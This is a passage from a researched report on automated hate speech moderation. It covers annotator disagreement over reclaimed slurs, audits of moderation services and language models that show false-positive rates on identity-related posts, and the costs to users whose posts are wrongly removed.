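Part of the dialect problem began with the people who labelled the data that classifiers learn from. Sap and colleagues asked paid online workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also learned its likely dialect, and some were prompted to consider the author's likely race. Asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5 per cent said yes when they saw only the text, 33.1 per cent when they knew the dialect, and 30.1 per cent when they were prompted to consider race.

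The new labels may not have been better. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. A later study by some of the same researchers, which Sabadin and colleagues summarise, found that workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. The obvious response is to have members of the group do the labelling.

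### When members of the group disagree

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators from the communities concerned to judge uses of the n-word, the f-word (the slur against gay men, not the swear word) and the b-word. They chose 100 texts with each slur, about half of them tweets and most of the others from an existing hate speech collection. Six annotators judged the n-word texts, six the f-word texts and nine the b-word texts. The annotators answered up to seven questions about each text, including whether the slur was derogatory, whether it was reclaimed, and whether a moderation model should report the text as hate speech.

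The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like the kappa used in earlier sections, it corrects for chance, but it can handle any number of annotators and skipped answers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As before, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, while a negative value means that people disagree more than chance would predict. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high. Suppose half of all answers to a yes-or-no question are yes. Two annotators would disagree on 50 per cent of the texts if they guessed, on 42.5 per cent with an alpha of 0.15, and on 10 per cent with an alpha of 0.80.

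Average alpha across the questions was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The table gives the details, with percentages showing the share of answers in favour of reporting.

| | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement (alpha) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Agreement on whether the slur is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on whether and how it is reclaimed | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
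| Would report it if the author belongs to the group | 29% | 24% | 41% |
| Agreement on that | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Would report it if the author is an outsider | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| Agreement on that | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

The annotators agreed most on whether a slur was derogatory, but even there the highest alpha was 0.33. On the question about reclaiming, they could choose pride in belonging to the group, camaraderie among its members, or "neither". All annotators chose the same answer for only 3 to 7 per cent of texts, nearly always "neither". Merging pride and camaraderie into one answer raised full agreement to 11 to 13 per cent.

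The missing context strongly affected whether annotators would report a text. For texts with the n-word, the share in favour of reporting was 24 per cent when annotators imagined an author from the group and 54 per cent when they imagined an outsider. Perspective's identity-attack score was much closer to the judgement about outsiders. Its average distance from the share of annotators who would report the text was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author belonged to the group. The score was never below 0.40 for these texts.

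In one of the simpler errors, Perspective gave a high score to a remark that smoking 20 cigarettes at once is insanity, because the writer used the British slang word for cigarettes.

### What the interviews added

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest several reasons for the disagreement, including where and when people had grown up. One interviewee described the b-word as a more open attack on women in some places outside the United States, while another thought that Americans also used it flippantly. Interviewees thought that older speakers mostly used it as an insult and that younger ones were more likely to reclaim it.

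Other reasons concerned who counts as a member of the group. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought gay men who are not trans had reclaimed it for themselves. By the study's definition, this person belonged to the community that had reclaimed the slur, but they saw themselves as an outsider to it. The same interviewee asked whether sparing one reader from harm was worth harming the people who use the word among themselves, and had no answer.

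Both interviewees who discussed the n-word thought that only Black people should use it, so the negative alpha for outsiders is surprising. Perhaps some annotators would report any use by an outsider, while others would first consider what the outsider said. Giving a classifier the author's race would not determine which rule it should apply.

### How much weight the disagreement can bear

Chance and colleagues had 21 annotators, too few to represent three large communities, and they do not claim otherwise. They recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, all networks for people in artificial intelligence, so the annotators were unusually well informed about moderation. Fewer than half of the 54 people who filled in the screening survey completed the task. The texts were also atypical, because the team chose ones that another classifier had rated either highly toxic or harmless.

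It is also unclear how much of the disagreement was about values. The annotators saw each post without its thread or the author's profile, and often had to guess what it was about. Two people gave opposite answers on one tweet about women who "want a lemonade moment" because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. More context would probably have led those two to agree, but it would not have changed the trans interviewee's view of the f-word. Because everyone saw the same bare text, the study cannot show which kind of disagreement was more common. Showing half the annotators the thread as well would help to separate the two.

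Chance and colleagues also gave their annotators no training and no written rule to apply. They asked them what they would want a model to report. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, distinguishes collections meant to record the range of people's views from collections meant to enforce one policy. A single label per text is suitable for enforcing a policy but can't record a range of views. A forum that bans all slurs except in quotations could probably get its moderators to agree far more often than these annotators did, though some members would object to the rule.

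However, low agreement is common even when labellers have detailed guidelines, according to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that labellers disagreed about 48.7 per cent of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab. Among 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 were disputed over whether they were hate speech or merely offensive. In the other 545, at least one person thought the post was normal, and this kind of dispute matters most for false positives.

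Labels are still useful because a forum has to decide what to do with each post, even if it decides to leave the post up. The usual practice is to take a majority vote of annotators, which discards how close the vote was. If four of six annotators would report a post, the classifier learns the same "yes" as it does from a unanimous vote. Recording the share instead (0.67) lets the classifier learn that the case is doubtful, and lets the forum act automatically only where nearly everyone agrees.

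In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer moderation systems and language models on the same 300 texts. They used majority labels, but caution that people had also disagreed about the answers. Agreement between the systems and the majority was poor, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Human disagreement explains part of that result, since no system can match a divided group, but it cannot explain errors that all go in one direction. One of the eight systems, WildGuard, flagged every text that the majority considered reclaimed.

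They advise letting software decide only where the meaning does not depend on who is speaking, and sending the rest to human reviewers. If the annotators in *IYKYK* are any guide, two reviewers from the same community could easily reach opposite decisions on the same use of a reclaimed slur. A forum would therefore do better to ask several reviewers and to agree in advance on a rule for split votes.

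## How often do current systems wrongly flag posts about identity?

In audits run between 2024 and 2026, systems wrongly flagged anywhere from about 1 per cent of harmless texts to all of them. Perspective API's rate alone ranged from 1 per cent on one collection to 42 per cent on another. Systems usually pass plain sentences about a group but often flag harmless texts that contain slurs, swearing or other words common in abuse. Nobody has measured the rate for live posts in which people describe themselves. The available figures all come from texts that researchers collected, wrote or generated with software.

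### Five commercial services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services that score texts for other websites. They ran the main tests in March and April 2024 and repeated them that summer, with consistent results. OpenAI has since replaced the model they tested, and Perspective is about to close.

The texts came from four collections, which the team balanced so that half the texts in each were hateful. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences about minority groups, and its insults are mostly indirect. SBIC (the Social Bias Inference Corpus) contains social media posts, many of which hint at stereotypes. Civil Comments consists of longer comments, and HateXplain of short posts. The table shows the share of harmless texts that each service flagged.

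| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

A low rate of wrong flags can mean that a service flags very little. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2 per cent of ToxiGen's harmless sentences, but it missed 75 per cent of the hateful ones. Google's service missed under 2 per cent of the toxic texts in Civil Comments but wrongly flagged 58 per cent of the harmless ones. Amazon's service did best on Civil Comments, missing about 8 per cent of the toxic texts and wrongly flagging about 8 per cent of the harmless ones. Even that would be too many errors for automatic removal on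 a real platform, where hateful posts are so rare that wrong flags would greatly outnumber correct ones.

The choice of threshold was part of the problem. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one 83 per cent of the time, but it classified only 62 per cent of the sentences correctly. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate but also wrongly flagged more harmless sentences.

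Some errors were concentrated on particular groups. Of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, 200 were hateful, but Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

### How much the word "gay" adds to a score

The rates in the table cover all harmless texts, whatever words they contain. To isolate the effect of naming a group, Hartmann and colleagues ran an identity-swap test. They used 25,738 pairs of sentences built from the templates that Jigsaw had written for its own test, and another 9,190 pairs built from HateXplain posts. In each pair, one sentence named a minority group and the other named the corresponding majority group. The result for each pair is a simple subtraction:

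swap score = score of the sentence about the majority group − score of the sentence about the minority group

A negative result means the service gave the sentence about the minority group a higher hate score. The average for "gay" was −0.24, and the highest possible score is 1. At that average, a harmless sentence that scores 0.30 when it is about the majority group would score 0.54 when it is about gay people, and a forum with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. The broader label "LGBTQ+" averaged only −0.05, so the result depends heavily on the word used.

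Amazon's service had the largest gaps against Muslim and Jewish people, but only in harmless sentences. Terms for Latin American people mostly scored lower than the term for white people, which makes harmless posts less likely to be flagged but may let abuse through. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall. The test provides little evidence about disability, because the templates contain no disability terms and few of the HateXplain posts do.

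Score gaps were generally smaller in hateful sentences, because when the rest of a sentence already pushes its score close to the maximum of 1, the group's name can add very little. A forum that checks only how well a tool detects abuse could therefore miss this bias.

To find out what kinds of harmless text the services flagged, the team drew a random 5 per cent of the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain, which gave 928 wrongly flagged texts. They estimated how much each word contributed to the score, and two of the researchers sorted the texts into types. They counted a text as a neutral identity mention if the group's name was the only word that raised the score and the sentence was otherwise neutral. The table shows four of the types as a share of each service's errors.

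| Service | Neutral identity mention | Descriptive statement | Counterspeech | Reclaimed language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 16% | 9% | 6% |
| Google | 18% | 35% | 9% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 15% | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| Perspective | 6% | 16% | 9% | 0% |

Neutral mentions thus made up between 6 and 27 per cent of the wrong flags, with Microsoft's service highest. These figures do not show how often the services wrongly flagged neutral mentions, because the researchers did not count how many the services correctly let through.

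The sorting also suggests that some labels were wrong. The two researchers judged 2 to 13 per cent of the texts labelled harmless to be hateful, and were unsure about another 9 to 17 per cent. Their agreement was moderate to good (kappa 0.61, excluding texts that either of them was unsure about). The true false positive rates on ToxiGen and HateXplain are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the first table, though not by enough to make a rate of 40 per cent acceptable.

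### Twitch's AutoMod

The five commercial services give a website a score and leave the decision to its staff. AutoMod, the filter on the live-streaming platform Twitch, automatically holds back chat messages that it classifies as unacceptable, and the streamer or a moderator can then approve them. Each streamer chooses how strict the filter is.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod between December 2024 and January 2025. They used automated accounts to post in private streams more than 107,000 comments drawn from four collections. With its hate-speech filters at the maximum setting, AutoMod caught 22 per cent of the hateful messages.

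| Collection | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

DynaHate accounts for most of the wrong blocks. People wrote its texts to fool classifiers, and AutoMod did no better on them than it would have by blocking 41 per cent of them at random. Nearly three-quarters of the harmless DynaHate messages that it blocked contained swear words. The SBIC figure is also less clear than it looks, because the team counted a post as hateful only if every labeller found it offensive. Some of the "harmless" posts that AutoMod blocked may have offended most of the labellers.

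On ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus, AutoMod blocked few harmless messages, but it blocked few messages of any kind. To find out what it does respond to, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that it had let through and replaced the name of the group with a slur for the same group, and AutoMod then blocked all 110.

A filter that reacts to words will also block friendly uses of them. Twitch's rules allow some otherwise prohibited words when the writer clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way. To test whether Twitch's AutoMod filter follows this rule, researchers asked GPT-4o to write harmless sentences using 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at its middle setting, "Some Filtering", and 98.5 per cent at the maximum. One of the sentences was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their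 own way".

The 89.5 per cent figure is good evidence that AutoMod does not apply Twitch's exception for empowering uses, but it does not mean that AutoMod blocks nine in ten messages about identity. GPT-4o wrote all the test sentences, ten per phrase and about 200 in all, and the researchers chose the phrases because they were sensitive. One was the plural of the b-word, which GPT-4o put into a sentence about strong, independent women. AutoMod blocked only 2 per cent of ToxiGen's harmless sentences, which also concern minority groups.

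AutoMod does not seem to use the surrounding conversation either. The team posted 100 hateful messages, and AutoMod blocked 35. They then posted the same 100 mixed with 100 harmless ones, and AutoMod blocked the same 35.

### Seven systems, one set of sentences

A forum that switches moderation tools may find that the new one treats the same posts very differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Perspective API, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They generated about 1.3 million sentences by combining the word "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, and a stock phrase. Most were hateful, but nearly 319,000 were positive and 60,000 neutral.

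For positive sentences without slurs, most of the systems gave average scores below 0.02, while Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. An average doesn't show how many sentences a forum would flag. If every sentence scored 0.1, a forum with a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of them, but if one in ten scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0, it would flag a tenth. The 125 groups also included political movements and hate groups, which push the average up. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members and white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less.

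The systems differed most over sentences that praise a group but name it with a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as disguised hate. That is a fair reading when the writer is an outsider, but a Black writer could mean the same sentence as solidarity. A forum's choice of system therefore also determines how it treats reclaimed slurs, even if its administrators haven't considered them.

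Scores for hateful sentences also varied widely. Attacks on Christians averaged 0.588 with Perspective and 0.970 with Mistral's service. These gaps may exaggerate the disagreement, since the same score can mean different things in different systems. Mistral's service flags a text above 0.629, and OpenAI's appears to do so above about 0.40, so OpenAI's would probably flag a text scored 0.5 and Mistral's would not. Fasching and Lelkes found a similar inconsistency within the language models, which gave both a score and a yes-or-no verdict. The score at which the verdict changed from no to yes differed from group to group.

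### When one threshold fails one group

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a September 2026 replication, found that eight of nine hate speech classifiers wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome". The original *Hatebench*, a 2025 test of classifiers on machine-written text, had not found a particular problem with posts about gay people. The replication team had nine language models write hateful and harmless texts about 34 identity groups. They set each classifier to the threshold that gave it the best F1 over the whole collection.

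The problem disappeared when the team repeated the analysis on the original study's results, so they attribute it to their thresholds. This is plausible because, if harmless sentences containing "gay" tend to score higher than other harmless sentences, a threshold that is high enough for most groups can be too low for this one.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Perspective's 508 wrong flags on texts about gay people, mentioned earlier, cannot be turned into an error rate, because the study's design produced only 486 texts per group. The labels were also imperfect. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned them and agreed with a person on 88 per cent of the 900 texts the team checked. Its most common mistake was to label a harmless text hateful, which would hide some wrong flags.

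### Reclaimed slurs in 2026

The highest error rate in any of these audits is that of WildGuard, a safety model that flagged every reclaimed use of a slur in Chance and Chang's test. Overall, it was right 37 per cent of the time. About 59 per cent of the texts counted as reclaimed, so a program that labelled every text as reclaimed would have been right 59 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's newer moderation model did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

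The systems did worst on the n-word and best on the b-word. On the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than chance would predict, and the best kappa was 0.04. Chance and Chang point out that reclaimed uses of the b-word are common among dominant groups, whereas those of the n-word belong to Black communities, but their data cannot show that this caused the difference.

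Two features of the test may make the systems look worse than they are in practice. First, the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not tell the models this. A model that assumed the author was an outsider could have made a reasonable judgment on that basis. Second, WildGuard is designed to screen requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted its verdict of "harmful request" as "derogatory". Its 100% rate of wrong flags shows that it is unsuitable for social media posts, but is weak evidence about tools designed for them. The language models in the test (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 among them) date from 2024, and nobody has yet run the same test on their successors.

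### Giving every group the same test

Error rates are hard to compare between groups because tests often use different texts for different groups. HateCheck, a set of short sentences for testing classifiers, has 81 sentence templates with reclaimed slurs, but only for some groups. A classifier that often mislabels reclaimed slurs will therefore seem biased against those groups, even if it treats all groups the same in every other sentence.

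*Same Sentence, Different Construct* removes this difficulty by using only the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven of the set's groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. On 24 and 25 September 2026, the study ran the resulting 2,947 sentences through four language models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

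Its measure, excess error, is the difference between a model's errors for one group and its average errors for the other six on the same templates:

excess error for group *g* = (1 / |T|) × sum over all templates *t* of [ e(t, g) − (1/6) × sum over the six other groups *h* of e(t, h) ]

Here |T| is the number of templates, and e(t, g) is 1 if the model misjudges template *t* when it names group *g*, and 0 if it gets it right. The study calculates the figure separately for hateful templates, where an error is a miss, and for harmless ones, where an error is a wrong flag. Suppose there were only four harmless templates and the group of interest was Black people:

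| Template | Wrongly flagged when about Black people? | Wrongly flagged for how many of the other six groups? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (1) | 6 of 6 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B | Yes (1) | 0 of 6 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| C | No (0) | 3 of 6 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| D | No (0) | 0 of 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The differences add up to 0.5, and dividing by four gives 0.125, an excess of 12.5 percentage points. Template A contributes nothing to this excess because the model wrongly flags it for everyone, not just Black people.

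The correction made a large difference to the false positives. In the full HateCheck set, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 wrong flags for Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which other groups' sentences mostly did not contain. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points (margin of error 0.2 to 7.8), or three or four of the 96 harmless sentences. Most of the other differences also shrank towards zero. The exceptions for gay people in the full set came largely from reclaimed slurs and harmless words spelled like slurs.

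Encouragingly, these four language models mostly do not flag short, unambiguous sentences just for mentioning a minority. But excess error measures only differences in error between groups. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, about one in six, and these errors were spread evenly over the groups. An identity-swap test alone would not detect them.

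Some of the models' shared false positives have nothing to do with identity. All four models misjudged the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these were insults or threats against individuals, such as "You are human garbage", or attacks on people or things that HateCheck does not treat as protected. The models flagged these as hate speech, but HateCheck's definition excludes them. A forum that bans personal abuse would want such comments flagged anyway.

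The models differ in how well their confidence scores show which verdicts need checking. MiniMax's confidence was at least 0.9 for 84 per cent of its mistakes, so a moderator who reviewed only verdicts below that score would miss most of them. GLM's confidence scores distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones much better.

### Hate against women

The clearest bias in the study was in the hateful sentences that the models missed. Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful sentences about women than the average for the other groups, or about 27 of the 325. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek, 1.6 for GLM and 0.6 for MiniMax, though MiniMax's could be chance. HateCheck had already found in 2021 that classifiers trained on hate speech collections missed attacks on women at about twice the rate for other groups.

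The models' explanations for their verdicts suggest how the errors arise. Hy4 did not classify "I really can't stand women like you" as hate speech, and described it as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the same sentence named trans people, Hy4 classified it as hate speech and described it as aversion to a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 hateful templates that Hy4 missed only or mainly for women. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but they are what a moderator would see.

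The models could be defended on some of these sentences because the swap changes more than the group. English speakers routinely say "that woman" to point out an individual, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A threat to murder "that woman", which GLM classified as a hyperbolic expression of frustration, could be a threat against one person for reasons unrelated to her sex. HateCheck labels the sentence hateful whichever group it names, and some readers would disagree. The defence does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which attacks all women and which Hy4 also missed.

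Telling the models that sex is a protected characteristic did not clearly help. When the study added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition also raised Hy4's excess for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and some of Hy4's explanations mentioned this omission. A forum that writes its own rule for a language model should therefore name every group it wants to protect, though naming a group may not be enough.

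### Why the figures differ so much

The rate of wrongful flags depends most on the kind of text. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of harmless texts in ToxiGen and 41.1 per cent in HateXplain, a larger difference than the one between OpenAI's and Amazon's services on any of the four collections. Invented sentences are usually clear, and their makers know what they mean. Real posts can be cryptic, and the people who label them often disagree, so some "errors" on real posts are disputes over the label. However, the sentences that GPT-4o invented for the Twitch test produced AutoMod's highest error rates, because each contained a phrase chosen to trigger it.

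Newer systems do better on clear sentences. In Fasching and Lelkes's comparison, the four general language models gave positive sentences much lower scores than Perspective did, and the four models from September 2026 judged nearly all of HateCheck's sentences correctly. There is less sign of progress on reclaimed slurs, where a system's performance depends little on its age and the text often lacks the information needed to judge it. A forum that replaces an old classifier with a recent language model can therefore expect far fewer wrong flags on sentences like "I am gay", but a smaller improvement for members who use reclaimed slurs among friends.

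The mix of test items affects comparisons between groups in every audit that doesn't control for it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that if one group's texts include more borderline cases, its error rate will rise even if the service is unbiased, so they added the swap test. On false positives, they found a clear penalty for "gay" in the five older services, while the 2026 study found almost none in newer language models on shared templates. The difference probably reflects real progress, but the two studies tested different systems on different sentences, and one compared scores while the other compared verdicts.

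### The missing measurement

None of these audits shows how often a live platform wrongly flags people who write about their own identity. Civil Comments comes closest because its comments are real, but its identity labels do not show whether the writer belongs to the group mentioned. The Twitch audit tested a live filter, but its messages came from existing collections and a language model. Few of the test sentences resemble a post such as "as a disabled woman, I hate these stairs", which combines an identity with a complaint and might also include swearing.

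Measuring this rate would require a random sample of posts in which people describe themselves, a judgement of each post by people who know the group, and a record of what the platform did. If the true rate were about 5 per cent, roughly 460 harmless posts would be enough to estimate it to within two percentage points. A similar sample of other harmless posts would show whether the rate was unusually high.

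Access to removed posts is the larger obstacle. Researchers who collect posts from a public page miss those that moderation has already removed, including the ones removed wrongly. Tonneau and colleagues reduced this problem on Twitter by collecting tweets about ten minutes after posting. That method does not work for a filter like AutoMod, which acts before anyone else can read the message. Only the platform has a full record of the posts such a filter stops.

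## What does a wrongly flagged post cost the person who wrote it?

Someone whose post is wrongly flagged can lose the post, their account, an audience, income, and the hours an appeal takes. Some then use coded language, say less about themselves, or leave. Platforms rarely open their removal records to outsiders, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews. People can describe how a removal affected them, but they often don't know why it happened.

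### Lost posts and accounts

In the autumn of 2020, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, 2021) asked 909 adults in the United States whether a social media site had taken down something they posted, or their account, in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Twenty-nine per cent said they had lost a post this way, and 12 per cent an account.

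Transgender participants reported losing both posts (46 against 26 per cent) and accounts (19 against 10 per cent) more often than cisgender (not transgender) participants. Conservatives lost posts more often than political moderates (34 against 25 per cent) and accounts about twice as often (21 against 10 per cent). Black participants lost accounts more often than white participants (16 against 10 per cent), but the difference in lost posts was not statistically significant.

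People also disagree with correct removals, so these figures don't show how many were mistakes. The team analysed descriptions of what the sites had taken down from 207 trans, Black or conservative people who had lost a post or an account. Two of the researchers compared the descriptions with the sites' rules. The table shows the share of each group that had lost each kind of content. Some people belong to more than one group.

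| Kind of content lost | Conservative (70 people) | Trans (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false claims | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Posts about Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Hate speech | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| Content removed as adult although it followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
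| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

The researchers judged that many of the conservatives' posts had broken a rule. One man who had written that he hated LGBT people told them that this was the truth, not hate speech. Trans participants more often lost posts that seemed to follow the rules. Tumblr classified a post about being gay as adult content, and one participant's coming-out post disappeared from Facebook within an hour. Facebook removed a Black participant's anti-racist post as hate speech. The participant believed this was because it mentioned white people negatively.

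The comparison between groups is less certain than it looks because the researchers, who describe themselves as politically liberal, never saw the posts and relied on participants' accounts of them. Also, the most common wrongful removals among trans participants came from rules on nudity and sex, which a hate speech classifier does not apply.

Whether a post was wrongly flagged sometimes depends on the definition of hate speech. One trans participant wrote "Men are trash" about their own sexual assault, and Facebook removed the post. That removal was correct under a rule that protects every sex equally, but Haimson and colleagues call such posts a grey area because criticising a dominant group differs from attacking a marginalised one.

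The survey can't show whether software was responsible either. Of the people who had lost a post, 68 per cent thought the platform had removed it, 23 per cent blamed a user acting as moderator, and 14 per cent were unsure. Some confused the two, for instance by blaming Reddit for a decision made by a forum's volunteer moderators. Mayworm and colleagues describe how users make up their own theories about unexplained removals. *(In)visible moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022), a study of Twitch and Reddit, found that researchers also have difficulty assessing bias when the process behind a removal is largely invisible.

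Haimson and colleagues cite a news report that Facebook researchers tested a proposed automated system for Instagram in 2019 and found it would be 50 per cent more likely to disable a Black user's account than a white user's. Managers stopped the research, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva et al., 2021) used Perspective API to score tweets. Some well-known drag queens' accounts had higher average toxicity scores than those of prominent white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults and use reclaimed slurs. The study did not measure removals, so it shows the risk of moderating by these scores, but not what any drag queen lost.

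### Lost reach and income

A site can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. Users call this shadowbanning when the site doesn't tell the author. This harm is the hardest to prove, because an author whose post gets no likes can't easily tell whether anyone saw it.

In one well-documented case, TikTok admitted in 2019 that a leaked rulebook had told moderators to hold back videos by disabled people, supposedly to protect them from bullying (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *Vulnerable, Victimized, and Objectified*). TikTok apologised and dropped the policy. The videos lost their audience because of who was in them, though the cause was a written rule that moderators followed rather than a classifier's mistake.

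Heung and colleagues surveyed 50 disabled content creators in the United States, Canada and Europe, and interviewed 20 of them. They found that platforms wrongfully censored posts about disability. They also cite an earlier study in which YouTube automatically replaced a video's thumbnail because it showed a prosthetic leg.

The evidence on income comes mostly from creators' own reports. Heung and colleagues cite a study in which creators said that videos with LGBTQ-related keywords often lost viewers and advertising money. A creator can see earnings fall without knowing whether the cause was a flag, a change in the site's recommendations, or an audience that had moved on. A member of a small forum is more likely to miss the chance to take part in a discussion, because a comment that waits two days for approval may appear after everyone has left.

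The *2026 Social Media Safety Index* from GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, also concludes that platforms disproportionately suppress LGBTQ content, citing removals, lost advertising money, needless age limits and shadowbanning. Its platform scores, which range from 29 out of 100 for X to 56 for TikTok, rate policies and product features on 14 points and do not measure how often moderation goes wrong.

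GLAAD relies largely on news reports and other people's research for its evidence of suppression itself. One fairly specific example is that Meta prevented teenagers for months in late 2024 from finding posts with hashtags such as #lesbian and #trans, under a policy on sexually suggestive content. GLAAD acknowledges that platforms also restrict non-LGBTQ content without good reason.

### One post and five reviews

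Reversing a wrong removal can take a lot of work, as it did for an Instagram post about Arabic insults. The Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Instagram's owner, Meta, gives the full history in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022).

In November 2021 an account devoted to queer life in Arab culture posted a series of pictures. Each showed a word that people use to insult men they consider effeminate. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the author had been called one of these words, did not condone them, and wanted to reclaim their power. Meta's rules allow slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, as well as hate speech that they quote to condemn it. Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, then reviewed the post:

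| Review | What prompted it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user reported nudity or sexual activity | Leave up |
| 2 | A user reported sexual solicitation | Remove as hate speech |
| 3 | The author appealed | Restore |
| 4 | A user reported hate speech | Remove as hate speech |
| 5 | The author appealed again | Keep removed |

The author then appealed to the Board. Before the Board took the case, a Meta employee happened to notice the removal and sent it to an internal team, which decided the post had not broken the rules and restored it. In June 2022 the Board agreed that the removal was a clear error. It pointed out that Meta's staff are far less likely to notice a mistake if the post is not in English or the account has few American followers.

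Human moderators made all five decisions about this post, and their review did not protect its author. A majority vote would not have helped either, since three of the five thought the post broke the rules. All five worked from the same internal guidance, which Meta supplied only in English. Meta could not explain the mistakes because its moderators do not record their reasons. It measured the overall accuracy of its hate speech decisions but did not check how well moderators distinguished reclaimed slurs from hateful ones.

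Meta had objected to the pictures of two words, but the author lost the whole series because Instagram had no way to remove a single picture from it. The Board considered removing the whole series disproportionate even if one picture had broken the rules. It recommended that Meta translate its guidance into Arabic and explain publicly how it compiles, applies and audits its lists of slurs. These recommendations do not bind Meta. After the Board took the case, the company removed one of the words from its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa.

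Some of the people the Board consulted warned against treating any slur as fully reclaimed, since some readers will hear an insult whatever the writer meant. Chance and colleagues' annotators disagreed about this too. But this author had explained the post's purpose in the caption, so the moderators did not have to guess.

Some people have to appeal repeatedly. Index on Censorship, a group that campaigns for free expression, describes Violette, who promotes a queer cabaret on Instagram and appeals against account suspensions with a lawyer's help, in letters that compare each accusation with the posts concerned. Most of the suspensions follow reports from users who call the account inappropriate or sexually explicit, and Violette believes people who dislike the cabaret report it repeatedly to get it taken down. A volunteer or a teenager on a small forum is unlikely to have a lawyer, and many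 will give up on the post.

### Writing in code, saying less and leaving

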